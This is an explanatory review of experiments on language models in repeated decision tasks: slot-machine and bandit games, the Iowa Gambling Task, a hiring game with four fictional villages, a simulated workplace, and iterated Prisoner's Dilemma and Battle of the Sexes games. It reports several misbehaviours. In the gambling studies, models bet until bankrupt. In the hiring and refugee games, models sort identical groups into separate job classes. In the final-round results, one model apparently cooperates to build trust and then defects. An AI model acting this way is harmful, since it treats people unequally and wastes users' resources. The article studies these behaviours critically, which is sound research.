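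A greedy policy always chooses the arm with the best average so far, which is enough to cause lock-in even without a preference between the arms. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now long out of date, with several baselines, including a greedy agent. In their main game, one of five buttons paid 60% of the time and the other four paid 40%. The greedy agent pressed each button once and then always chose the one with the best average.

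The best button gives no reward on its first try with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward on its first try with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. Both happen in about 35% of runs. In those runs, the greedy agent never presses the best button again, because that button's average is 0 and another button's average can never fall back to 0.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 behaved in much the same way. In more than 60% of its 20 runs, each 500 rounds long, it tried the best button a handful of times and then never returned to it. Two standard algorithms that keep exploring, UCB (upper confidence bound) and Thompson sampling, rarely failed like this. UCB adds a bonus to its estimate for any button it has seldom tried. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each button from the evidence so far and picks the button with the highest value.

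Some combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way: they spread their choices almost evenly and never settled on the better button. The only combination that did well gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average reward and room to reason before answering. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had to look for patterns in the choices because, with 10 or 20 runs per combination, the total rewards were too noisy to separate good combinations from bad ones.

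Reasoning also helped the Gemma models explore, but they still explored too little. When Schmied and colleagues let the 27-billion-parameter model reason before each choice, it tried 65% of the ten buttons within 50 rounds. Without reasoning, models of all three sizes tried about 25%. An agent that pressed buttons at random would try more than 99%. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, they still took the greedy action in 64% of cases. Further training that rewarded the models for good results increased their exploration, but it was still not optimal.

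### Recency behind human-looking totals

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that totals can hide how a player reaches its choices. They gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash four tasks, each with 100 choices between options A and B. After every choice, the player saw what both options had paid, so it could learn without exploring. The models received the history either as a conversation or as a full record repeated in every prompt. Each combination had 40 simulated players. For comparison, 110 people each did one of the tasks.

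The table gives the share of choices that went to B. The last column gives the expected share for a player who always picks the previous round's winner and breaks ties at random.

| Option A | Option B | People | Models | Copies the last winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 71% | 74–90% | 90% |
| Always 0 | −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) | 28% | 14–49% | 10% |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 or 0, paying whenever A pays | 91% | 59–96% | 75% |
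| 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 or 0, paying whenever A doesn't | 65% | 50–61% | 50% |

The models look roughly human on these totals. In the first task, both people and models mostly chose B, even though it loses 0.1 points per round on average, as if they gave too little weight to the rare loss of 10. But a player who remembered only one round would also mostly choose B.

Horowitz and Plonsky therefore looked at choices after a rare event. When B had just lost 10, the models rarely chose it in the next round, but one round later they had almost entirely gone back to it. People followed a slower, wave-like pattern, in which they were least sensitive to the rare loss three rounds after it and then gradually became more wary again. Unlike any of the models, people also tended to change their choice after any surprise, even one that should have reassured them. Those who had chosen A moved to B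 after 58% of B's large losses, compared with 48% of its small gains.

Averaged over the four tasks, the models chose the previous round's winning option in 78% to 91% of rounds, compared with 67% for people. A slightly different rule, staying after a gain and switching after anything else, fitted GPT-4o mini with a conversational history even better (88% against 78%). Both rules use only the latest round. Including the full record in every prompt weakened this reliance on the latest round in some cases. With the full record, Gemini chose the option with the better average in 96% of rounds of the third task, but in the fourth it still chose the previous round's winner 88% of the time.

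This seems to contradict the planet game, where a failure hardly affected the next choice. The feedback may explain the difference, because a player who sees that the other option has just given a larger reward has an explicit reason to switch, whereas finding a planet empty reveals nothing about the other planet. The experiments also used different models. Together, they do not support a general claim that language models over-react or under-react to recent results.

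### Slot machines and the freedom to choose a bet

In a bandit task with a fixed number of rounds, the player can't choose to stop. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a task that allowed stopping. Each model started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, an average return of 90 cents per dollar bet. In every round the model could bet again or stop. Each bet was $10 in the fixed condition, while in the variable condition the model chose an amount from $5 to $100. The prompt could include any combination of five optional passages, such as the odds of winning or an instruction to set a target, which gave 32 versions. Each model played 50 games with each version in each condition.

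| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Average loss, fixed | Average loss, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | $1.69 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | $1.60 | $7.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3% | 48% | $5.34 | $27.00 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 21% | $4.90 | $51.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72% | $9.96 | $59.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5% | $4.25 | $16.99 |

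A player who knows the odds and maximises expected value would stop at once and keep the $100. By that baseline, all six models bet too much, even with fixed bets. But not every prompt included the odds, and a player who doesn't know them might reasonably try a few small bets.

Bankruptcy rates also exaggerate the difference between the conditions, because they depend on the size of each bet as well as the total amount gambled. A player with $100 loses $10 on average whether they place one $100 bet or ten $10 bets. The single bet bankrupts them 70% of the time, and the ten smaller bets 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

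Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control with the same maximum bet in both conditions. In one, the model had to bet the maximum each time, and in the other it could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, with all five optional passages in the prompt, bankruptcy was more common with a choice at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points. With a $70 maximum, Gemini-2.5-Flash went bankrupt in 62% of games when it could choose and 20% when it couldn't. Its average bet was smaller when it could choose ($48 against $65), but it played about twice as many rounds. Longer play explains part of the gap, but by the time total bets reached $200, 34% of the games with a choice had ended in bankruptcy, compared with 18% of the others. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either condition, so the freedom to choose was not enough on its own to bankrupt them.

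A further experiment with Llama-3.1-8B loosened the betting rules one step at a time. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the software set the bet at $70, in 5% when the model chose one bet and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could change its bet every round. Raising the maximum bet to $100 had no further effect (80%). After a first loss, the model bet again in 18% of games with the $70 bet and in all games with changeable bets, so the main difference was that it kept playing when it could change its bet.

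The evidence that models raised their bets to chase losses is less clear. After one loss, models with variable bets increased the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58%. The increase was 10% with fixed bets, where the share rises only because the balance has shrunk. But Lee and colleagues counted every fall in the share as zero, so random variation in bet size also produces an average rise. For example, a player with a steady balance who bet $10 or $20 at random would show an average rise of 25%. Testing an agent that bet at random would have shown how much of the 58% came from random variation.

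The gap between fixed and variable bets was stable across four temperatures and four groups of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the only model where the effect of temperature was checked.

Lee and colleagues studied the effect of goals with a second game, which offered a safe exit and three gambles that each lost 10% of the stake on average. The safest gamble had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times the stake, and the riskiest had a 10% chance of paying nine times. Telling the models to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate across all six from about 19% to 36%. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 16% to 50%, while Gemma-2-9B's stayed at 11%. Telling the models to maximise reward had no clear effect.

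Some of this is the model following its instructions. A player who has $100 and wants $200 can't get there by stopping, and since every dollar bet loses ten cents on average, a few risky bets can offer a better chance than many cautious ones. Following instructions doesn't explain as easily why the models raised their targets during play. On a strict count, four of the models did so in 29% to 37% of games with the instruction and almost never without it, although a model can't raise a target it hasn't stated.

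### How far the word "addiction" fits

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of behaviour and do not claim that models feel craving or withdrawal. They base the term on clinical signs of problem gambling, including loss of control over bets, chasing losses and raising one's goals during play. The bankruptcies and continued betting after losses are changes in behaviour, while the raised targets are statements that matter only to the extent that the models bet accordingly.

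The evidence on the models' reasoning comes only from the wording of their replies. Lee and colleagues searched the replies for phrases about recovering losses, which became more common with variable bets in five of the six models and with the goal instruction in all six. They did not check the keyword rules against human judgement. One reply they present as typical of loss recovery, from GPT-4.1-mini, mentions the temptation to bet more after three losses and then warns that this could use up the money. The wording also does not always match the behaviour. Phrases about patterns and streaks became less common in Llama-3.1-8B with variable bets, although it went bankrupt most often.

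Much of the excessive betting may come from models failing to work out that the game loses money on average. Prompts that included both the payout and the win rate gave models enough information to calculate this, but bankruptcies were only slightly lower than with other prompts that had the same number of optional passages (28% against 36% with three passages). In a separate experiment, the prompt explained that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. With variable bets, bankruptcies then fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 15% to none for Gemma-2-9B, and from 82% to 47% for Llama-3.1-8B. Not knowing that the game loses money therefore cannot fully explain Llama's betting.

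In the two models whose internals they could inspect, Lee and colleagues also found that adding a direction built from a model's own bold bets made it bet more. This shows that an internal state can drive the size of a bet, but an internal state could also drive the size of sensible bets.

The word "develop" in the title is harder to defend than "addiction-like" because each game was a separate run, so the study could not show a habit growing from one session to the next. The six models were small or low-cost ones from 2024 and 2025, and their bankruptcy rates may not apply to current systems.

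### Induced emotion and the Iowa Gambling Task

In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player starts with a $2,000 loan and draws 100 cards from four decks, and has to learn from the results which decks are worth choosing. Decks A and B pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. Decks C and D pay only $50 a card but make money overall because their penalties are smaller. The score is the number of cards drawn from C and D minus the number drawn from A and B.

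*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the task to test whether an emotional context changes a model's choices. De Vries and colleagues had earlier found that people's mood affected how quickly their results improved. Each model first described an imagined scene that would cause happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. This description stayed in the context during the game.

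Six models were first asked to rate their own feelings after the scene, on one scale from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to excited. The ratings fell roughly where psychologists place the same emotions in people. This doesn't show that the models were in an emotional state, since they could have rated the feeling the scene described.

Four of the models then played the game as three kinds of agent. One saw only the record of past rounds, another also wrote brief reasoning before each choice, and the third kept short notes on its strategy. Ho and colleagues ran each configuration 18 times and found no significant average effect of emotion on the scores, so the scenes changed what the models reported about themselves but did not reliably change their choices.

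Some effects of anger appeared only in particular combinations of model and setup. Among GPT-oss-20b agents that kept notes and mostly chose the bad decks in the first 20 rounds, those in the anger condition tended to move less towards the good decks in the next 20. The other models showed at most a weak version of this pattern. Among agents that saw only the record, anger made Qwen2.5-7B choose the same deck three times in a row about 11 rounds earlier (p = 0.0003) but made GPT-oss-20b do so later.

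With four models and three kinds of agent, each measure involves twelve comparisons. If emotion had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have p < 0.05 about 46% of the time. The Qwen2.5-7B result would remain significant after correcting for this, but GPT-oss-20b showed the opposite result, so anger does not make every model commit early.

Ho and colleagues define "strategy lock-in" as the start of a three-card streak from one deck, a much weaker criterion than staying with one option for a whole run. A player drawing from the four decks at random would start its first such streak around round 19 on average, so an earlier streak does not necessarily mean a lasting commitment. Anger had no significant effect on the score in rounds 21 to 40 for any combination of model and agent.

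## A hiring game in which models form beliefs about identical groups

When the options in a repeated choice are groups of people, lock-in can lead to unequal treatment even if the player loses nothing by it. Psychologists have usually explained false stereotypes by people's motives, the limits of their thinking or a lack of information. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) proposed that false stereotypes can also arise because someone who keeps returning to whatever worked first never collects the evidence that would correct a false first impression. Wu and colleagues took a hiring game from this line of research and gave it to language models.

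### The game, round by round

In the prompt, the model is a hiring consultant in Toma City, a fictional town whose residents come from four villages (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The prompt lists 20 jobs, notes that jobs may require different kinds of skills, and offers a bonus for good hires. The jobs fall into four classes, based on how competent and how warm people expect the worker to be. Doctors rate high on both and janitors low on both. Lawyers are seen as competent but cold, and childcare aides as warm but less competent.

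A run has 40 rounds, with ten openings in each class in shuffled order. In each round, the prompt names one opening and a new applicant from each of the four villages, and the model recommends one applicant. The hire succeeds with probability 0.9, regardless of the job or village, and the software reports whether the model earned one point or none. The model is not given the 90% figure or any information about applicants except their village. It belongs to none of the villages, so favouritism towards its own group cannot affect its choices.

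Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt type. They used direct prompting, where the model gave only its answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, where it wrote out its reasoning first. They compared the models' choices with those of 200 people who had played the same game.

As with two equally good planets, every hiring policy earns the same on average (36 of the 40 points), so any evidence of bias must come from which villages get which jobs.

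### Measuring who gets which jobs

The stratification index measures how far a model funnels each village into particular classes of job. For each village, let p_j be the share of its hires that fall in class j. The entropy of these shares,

H(p) = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j,

measures in bits how widely the hires are spread. It is 2 for an even spread over four classes and 0 if all the hires are in one class. The index is

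SI = average over runs of [2 − average over villages of H(p)].

Suppose half of a village's hires are in the doctors' class and half in the lawyers'. The entropy is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit, so the village scores 2 − 1 = 1. A village that supplies only janitors and similar workers scores 2.

Fair random assignment scores above 0 because small samples are uneven. A village cannot split ten hires equally between four classes, and a random split is usually less even than the most even split possible. A split of 4, 3, 2 and 1 scores 0.15. If each of the ten hires is equally likely to fall in any class, the average score is about 0.25, which is also the figure Wu and colleagues report for random assignment.

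The index measures segregation between kinds of job, so it can fail to detect outright exclusion. If a model hired a Tufa for all 40 jobs, the Tufas would be spread evenly over the classes and the score would be 0, even though the other villages would get no work.

Between-group divergence compares the villages with one another in the same run. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two sets of shares p and q is

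JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2.

Two villages with the same mix of jobs score 0, and two with no class in common score 1. The measure averages this score over all pairs of villages and then over runs. The appendix refers to a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. The reported value for random assignment (0.29) fits the distance better, since the divergence would average about 0.1.

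The group assignment stochasticity index applies the same comparison to one village in two different runs, then averages over pairs of runs and over villages. If the Tufas become doctors in every run, their mix of jobs never changes and they score 0. If they are doctors in one run and janitors in the next, they score 1 for that pair. The index therefore separates a directional bias from lock-in, whereas the stratification index is calculated separately for each run and would be high for both.

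### How far the models stratified

People scored 0.84 on the stratification index, well above the 0.25 of random assignment. The frontier models of the time averaged 1.39, about 65% higher than people. Between-group divergence was also lowest for random assignment (0.29), higher for people (0.56) and highest for the models (0.69). Qwen 2.5 72B with chain-of-thought prompting was the most even-handed combination, and its stratification score of 0.89 was statistically indistinguishable from that of people.

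For comparison, suppose a player picks a village at random for the first opening in each class and then sticks with it. The run scores 2 if all four classes go to different villages, which happens only 9% of the time. Otherwise, at least one village gets two or more classes and the score is lower. The player's average score is about 1.3 if villages are weighted by their number of hires and about 1.5 if they are weighted equally. The models' average of 1.39 is therefore about what this player would score.

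OpenAI's o3 (1.83) and Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompting (1.79) went further. A score near 2 requires almost every village to have a class of its own, which rarely happens if the player settles each class separately. These models may have treated the game as a matching puzzle in which each village has its own speciality. The prompt describes applicants only by village but mentions different kinds of skills, which could encourage that reading.

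### Lock-in or associations from training

A model might also associate the names with particular jobs. If "Tufa" resembled words that the model associates with medicine, the Tufas would become doctors in run after run. Wu and colleagues used the stochasticity index to test for this. They also repeated the game with real groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and jobs that people stereotypically associate with them.

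| Player | Groups | Stratification | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Invented | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Average of frontier models | Invented | 1.39 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Invented | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| o3 | Invented | 1.83 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | Invented | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, direct | Real | 1.52 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | Real | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | Real | 1.41 | 0.22 |
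| Gemini 2.5 Flash, chain of thought | Real | 1.29 | 0.30 |

The models sorted people about as strongly with real groups as with invented ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored 0.60 with both types of prompt. But most models varied much more between runs with invented groups, which is good evidence that most of the pattern formed during the run. The sorting was more consistent with real groups, as one would expect if those associations came from training.

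The evidence is weaker for the two most stratified models. If a model gave each village its own class and assigned the classes at random, two runs would place a village in different classes three times out of four, for an index of about 0.75. The index for o3 was 0.48, which suggests that some villages tended to land in the same class across runs. Claude Sonnet 4's index was 0.30 with direct prompting, as low as a result with real groups. It rose to 0.61 with chain-of-thought prompting, so the consistency depended on the prompting method.

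Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had associations before receiving any feedback. Five of the models filled a single vacancy in a fresh conversation, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs, and the researchers computed a stratification index from each model's 400 answers. They concluded that the models had no prior associations because the scores, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, were all below the random baseline. But that baseline comes from runs of 40 hires, and chance produces much less unevenness over 400. A player who chose at random would score about 0.02 over 400 hires. Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompting had the highest score, 0.23. A strong preference for one village across all jobs could inflate this figure, since the other villages would have few hires, but the check does not rule out a slight initial association that grew during play.

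### Newer models and single-prompt benchmarks

Within each family of models, the newer and larger ones stratified significantly more. Claude Sonnet 4's index with direct prompting was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Newer and larger models do better than their predecessors on BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias with single questions. Across the models in the hiring game, those with fairer BBQ results tended to stratify more.

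Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. After a Tufa does well as a doctor, a stronger model hires another, while a weaker one may still choose haphazardly. The correlation with BBQ shows that a model with a good BBQ score can still have this kind of bias. It does not show that making a model fairer on single questions makes it less fair over repeated decisions, because newer models improve on many tests at once.

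The low scores of older models also do not necessarily mean that they hired fairly. A factor of more than eight implies that Claude 3 Haiku scored below about 0.22, no higher than random assignment. It could have reached that score by spreading jobs evenly or, unfairly, by hiring from one village for almost every job.

The models in these results date from 2024 and 2025. According to Tech Brew, the researchers later tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and again found that newer models stratified more than their predecessors.

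### What reduced the stratification

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the index in most of the models, though often not significantly. Raising the temperature to 1.5 did not significantly change the index for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen 2.5 72B's index fell (p = 0.04), but only to 0.91. Temperature has so little effect partly because a model that gives one village a probability of 99% at temperature 1, and splits the rest equally among the others, still gives that village about 94% at temperature 1.5. The researchers could test higher temperatures only with direct answers, because longer replies turned to gibberish after seven to ten rounds.

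The pattern also appeared in other settings. In one version the model assigned refugees from four small peoples of Siberia and the Caucasus to Canadian cities, and in another it assigned conscripts to military camps. Neither version awarded points. The average index was 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also stratified (1.11 and 1.42) when they played the hiring game as agents that reason and then act through a tool.

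Giving the model more information about each refugee helped more. Adding age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, adding education by 0.59 and adding both by 0.70. Hair colour and tattoo shape had smaller effects, together lowering it by 0.42. But the index only tracks ethnic group, so a model that stopped sorting refugees by ethnicity and began sorting them by education would seem fairer, even though the software had assigned education at random.

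Wu and colleagues then tried four changes to the instructions. They asked the model to be fair, told it that it valued equality and fairness, described the town as one that values diversity, or offered a bonus for variety. The first three sometimes helped, but less than the bonus did. Under the bonus, almost every combination of model and prompt scored lower than both random assignment and people given the same instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception and remained biased.

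The bonus for a hire was 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same village already in that class of job. The first Tufa in a class earns one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. Filling all ten openings in a class from one village earns about 2.9 points, whereas rotating through the villages earns about 6.7. Since every village succeeds equally often, rotation is the best policy, and it produces a more even split than random choice. The low scores show that the models could follow an incentive to rotate, which is different from having no tendency to stereotype. When the researchers gave each village a class of job that actually suited it, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

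### Whether sticking with a success is reasonable

One can object that the models were playing sensibly. Suppose a player knows nothing about the success rates and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After one Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the player's estimate for the next Tufa doctor is 2/3, while the estimate for an untried village is still 1/2. Hiring another Tufa is therefore the better bet, and at a true rate of 90% that hire will usually succeed too. A player who reasons this way will stratify the town without making a mistake or losing points on average.

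The objection is right about the best available policy, but equal treatment is a different standard. The applicants the model turns away are just as likely to succeed, and in a real town a few early results could confine everyone from one village to cleaning jobs.

The researchers also lowered the success rate to 10% for everyone. A run then has only about four successes, and the first hire in a class usually fails. By the same reasoning, one failure lowers the estimate to 1/3, so the player should try another village. If early successes alone caused the stratification, most of it should disappear.

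Much of it did, especially with chain-of-thought prompting, which partly supports the objection. But only GPT-4o with direct prompting and Claude Sonnet 4 with chain-of-thought prompting scored below the random baseline. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 with direct prompting and 0.31 with chain-of-thought prompting. Successes were so rare that a sensible response to good results can't easily explain the score of 1.23. It seems more likely that the model repeated earlier choices or assumed that each village must suit some kind of job.

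A smaller excess over random assignment would be weaker evidence, because a good learner who sees one rare success should go back to that village for similar jobs, which also produces some stratification. Running a standard learning algorithm such as Thompson sampling on the same task would show how much stratification to expect from a good learner, but Wu and colleagues compared the models only with random assignment and people.

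A uniform 10% is also unrealistic, so they asked GPT-4o what percentage of people could succeed in each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%. GPT-4o had been the fairest model with the uniform 10% rate. With the mixed rates, its index was 0.82 with direct prompting and 0.60 with chain-of-thought prompting.

Early commitment could do more harm if the villages really differed. In another version, each village had a 90% success rate in one class of job and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others, with a different best village for each class. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to name the village most likely to succeed at a job from each class. They were right 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds of hiring and 26.2% after 80, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers attribute this to the models' reliance on early feedback.

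The models learned less than they could have, but the differences would have been hard for anyone to detect. Forty rounds allow only two or three trials of each village in each class. Even someone who divided the trials equally and named the village with the best record would be right about a third of the time after 40 rounds and about 39% of the time after 80.

### Reputations in a simulated workplace

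In the hiring game a single model makes all the choices, whereas Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, studied a workplace made up of several copies of a model. All the agents had the same instructions, and they had numbers instead of names. In every episode, the software gave each agent a random task, such as data science, management or cleaning, and marked it a success with probability 0.8. All the agents saw the results and could then talk in pairs, in small groups or to everyone. At the end, they evaluated one another, and another model extracted from these evaluations which roles each agent seemed suited to.

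Some of the experiments continued with a boss agent that read the full history and assigned the tasks itself. The chance of success stayed at 0.8, so there were no real differences in ability for the boss to discover.

In one example run, particular agents had association scores of 0.8 to 1.0 with particular jobs, but averaged over all runs, the associations were nearly uniform. This combination is characteristic of lock-in. As a control, Guo and Xu replaced the numbers with profiles that gave age, gender and appearance. The averages were then uneven, ranging from 0.06 to 0.52. Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, had a score of 0.52 for data science, for example. The numbered agents therefore seem to have started without a shared association between a number and a job.

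Four indices summarise the agents' judgements. The role stereotyping index is

RSI = (C_max / C_total) × ln N,

where C_max is the highest score that any category received, C_total is the sum of all the scores and N is the number of categories. The group bias coefficient multiplies the share of ratings that agree by one minus their normalised entropy, so it is high when the agents share the same opinion. The competence attribution index compares average ratings for high-competence and low-competence jobs, and the stereotype intensity index measures the overall strength of judgements of warmth and competence.

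| Index | Random assignment | Assignment by a boss |
|---|---|---|
| Role stereotyping | about 0.7 | about 0.9 |
| Group bias | 0.3–0.5 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Competence attribution | 0.16–0.22 | 0.24–0.26 |

A feedback loop could explain these differences. An agent that happens to do well at a task gets it again, has more chances to succeed and becomes known for it. But the boss took over after a phase of random assignment, so the longer history may explain some of the differences. Repeated assignments also give the other agents more to report about an agent's work in one role, even if they judge the record fairly.

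The absolute values are harder to interpret because the paper does not report what the indices would be for random ratings. With four categories, the role stereotyping index is 0.35 for perfectly even scores and 1.39 when one category gets everything. As with the stratification index, a small set of random scores would give a value above the minimum. The random-assignment condition does not solve this problem, because it randomises the tasks but still lets the agents form opinions about the results.

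The word "stereotype" also fits this experiment less well than the hiring game. Each applicant in Toma City is a new person, so a model that favours the next Tufa is generalising from one member of a group to another. In the workplace, agent 3 is the same individual throughout, and its past results would normally be relevant to what it should do next. A model may decide on too little evidence that agent 3 is good at data science, but that is a belief about an individual rather than a group.

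Guo and Xu also used a model to check the logs for stereotypes. It detected them in 99% to 100% of cases for every family of models, and strong ones in 90% to 97%. For Claude, it detected stereotypes in 98% of cases with a boss and 100% without one. A detector that gives a positive result almost every time cannot measure the effect of a boss, and its false alarm rate cannot be estimated without logs known to be free of stereotypes.

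## Repeated games: inferring preferences from a series of moves

In bandits and hiring games, a random draw decides how each choice turns out. In a repeated game, the result also depends on another player, who can respond to earlier rounds. A model's moves then show how it treats a partner who has helped or harmed it. Researchers use these moves to infer the model's strategy or preferences, although the same moves often fit several strategies and preferences.

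### Two games and their payoffs

In the two best-known games of this kind, both players choose between two options at the same time. The payoffs below come from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). The first number in each cell is the player's score and the second is the partner's.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
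| Player cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Player defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. It earns 10 instead of 8 if the partner cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But both players earn more if they both cooperate, getting 8 each instead of the 5 each they get if they both defect.

If both players know which round is the last, the same reasoning applies to that round, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Since both will defect in the last round regardless, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

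The argument for always defecting fails when the players don't know when the game will end. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player first defects and then defects forever, and that the game continues after each round with probability δ. Cooperating throughout earns 8/(1 − δ) on average, and defecting from the start earns 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well if δ is 0.4 or more. According to *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), this kind of cooperation relies on trust, which is hard to restore after a betrayal, among both people and language models.

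The second game is a coordination game called "Battle of the Sexes". A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

| Battle of the Sexes | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player picks ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

A pair that takes turns between football and ballet for ten rounds earns 85 points each, and people often settle on this solution.

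A researcher can learn little from one move in either game. A player may defect out of greed or fear that the partner will defect, and a player who picks football may be stubborn or may be taking the first turn. Over several rounds, the researcher can measure how often a player cooperates after the partner cooperates and how often it cooperates after the partner defects. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, calls these two rates reciprocation and forgiveness.

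### One defection, and no way back

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all now long out of date. The models first played one another in 1,224 ten-round games drawn from six families of two-option games. They did well in games that reward self-interest and worse in those that require coordination, so the researchers examined one game of each kind in detail. The prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and the history of play, and named the options J and F. The researchers set the temperature to 0.

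In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one scripted partner defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected in every remaining round. This earned it 90 points, while cooperating throughout would have earned it 72 and raised the partner's total from 10 to 82. Because defecting also earned GPT-4 more points, these moves alone don't show whether it was refusing to forgive the first defection or maximizing its own score.

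When another partner always cooperated, GPT-4 also cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, although defecting would have earned 100. It was therefore not simply maximising its score, and the earlier partner's defection seems to have triggered its own. But when GPT-4 was told in the prompt that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, the most profitable response. When it was told instead that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection, so its willingness to forgive depended on its information about the partner.

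The researchers repeated the game with different letters, units, option orders and cover stories, and with more rounds. Joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two combinations of letters and units, both with payoffs in coins.

Ten rounds may also be too few to observe forgiveness. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2 shifted to steady defection within about ten rounds of a 100-round game. When the prompt included the full history, the model soon began to cooperate more, and it cooperated fully after round 50. When the prompt included only the latest ten rounds, it kept defecting until the end. The length of the history did not change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 behaved.

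### Failure to take turns

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play the Battle of the Sexes with a partner who alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. It earned 50 points, compared with 85 for a player who followed the alternation. The result was the same when the options were labeled with other letters and the payoffs were given in other units. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs, GPT-4 switched to whichever option gave it more points and kept choosing it.

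The researchers tested whether GPT-4 had noticed the pattern by asking it to predict the partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards as a player, and from round 3 as an observer of someone else's game. When they had it write down a prediction before each choice, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting, it alternated from round 5. GPT-4 could predict the pattern but didn't act on it unless the prompt made it predict first.

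A scripted partner that alternates rigidly might be unlike any real one, so in a further experiment 195 people played ten rounds of each game with GPT-4, either in its basic form or with the prediction step. They knew only that their partner could be a person or an artificial agent. In the Battle of the Sexes, people who played with the predicting version scored higher (p < 0.001) and matched its choices more often than those who played with the basic version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two groups' scores didn't differ (p = 0.64), though joint cooperation was slightly more common with the predicting version (p = 0.01).

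### Cooperation in a known last round

Cooperating in the last round always earns a player fewer points than defecting, and the partner has no later round in which to return the favour. A last-round choice is therefore better evidence of what a player values than an earlier one, if the player understands the rules. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round.

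Affonso tested 25 newer models, whose cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). In games of ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at first and still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87% and stayed above 54% through round 9, then dropped to 0% in round 10. GPT-5 Nano never exceeded 2.7%. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

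Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake and that Gemini builds up trust in order to exploit it at the end. The sudden drop shows that Gemini 3 Pro took account of the last round, but not that it planned to exploit anyone, because a player that cooperates only while it benefits from doing so would make the same moves. Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models may simply not apply backward induction to cooperation. The rates are averages over many partners, so some of Claude's decline could be retaliation against partners who had defected earlier.

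### Matching moves to known strategies

A strategy is a rule that assigns a move to every possible history. Four simple ones start by cooperating:

- Always cooperate ignores the partner's moves.
- Tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move.
- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own previous move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner's first defection and then always defects.

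The table shows what each would do (C for cooperate, D for defect) against a partner who defects in rounds 3 and 6.

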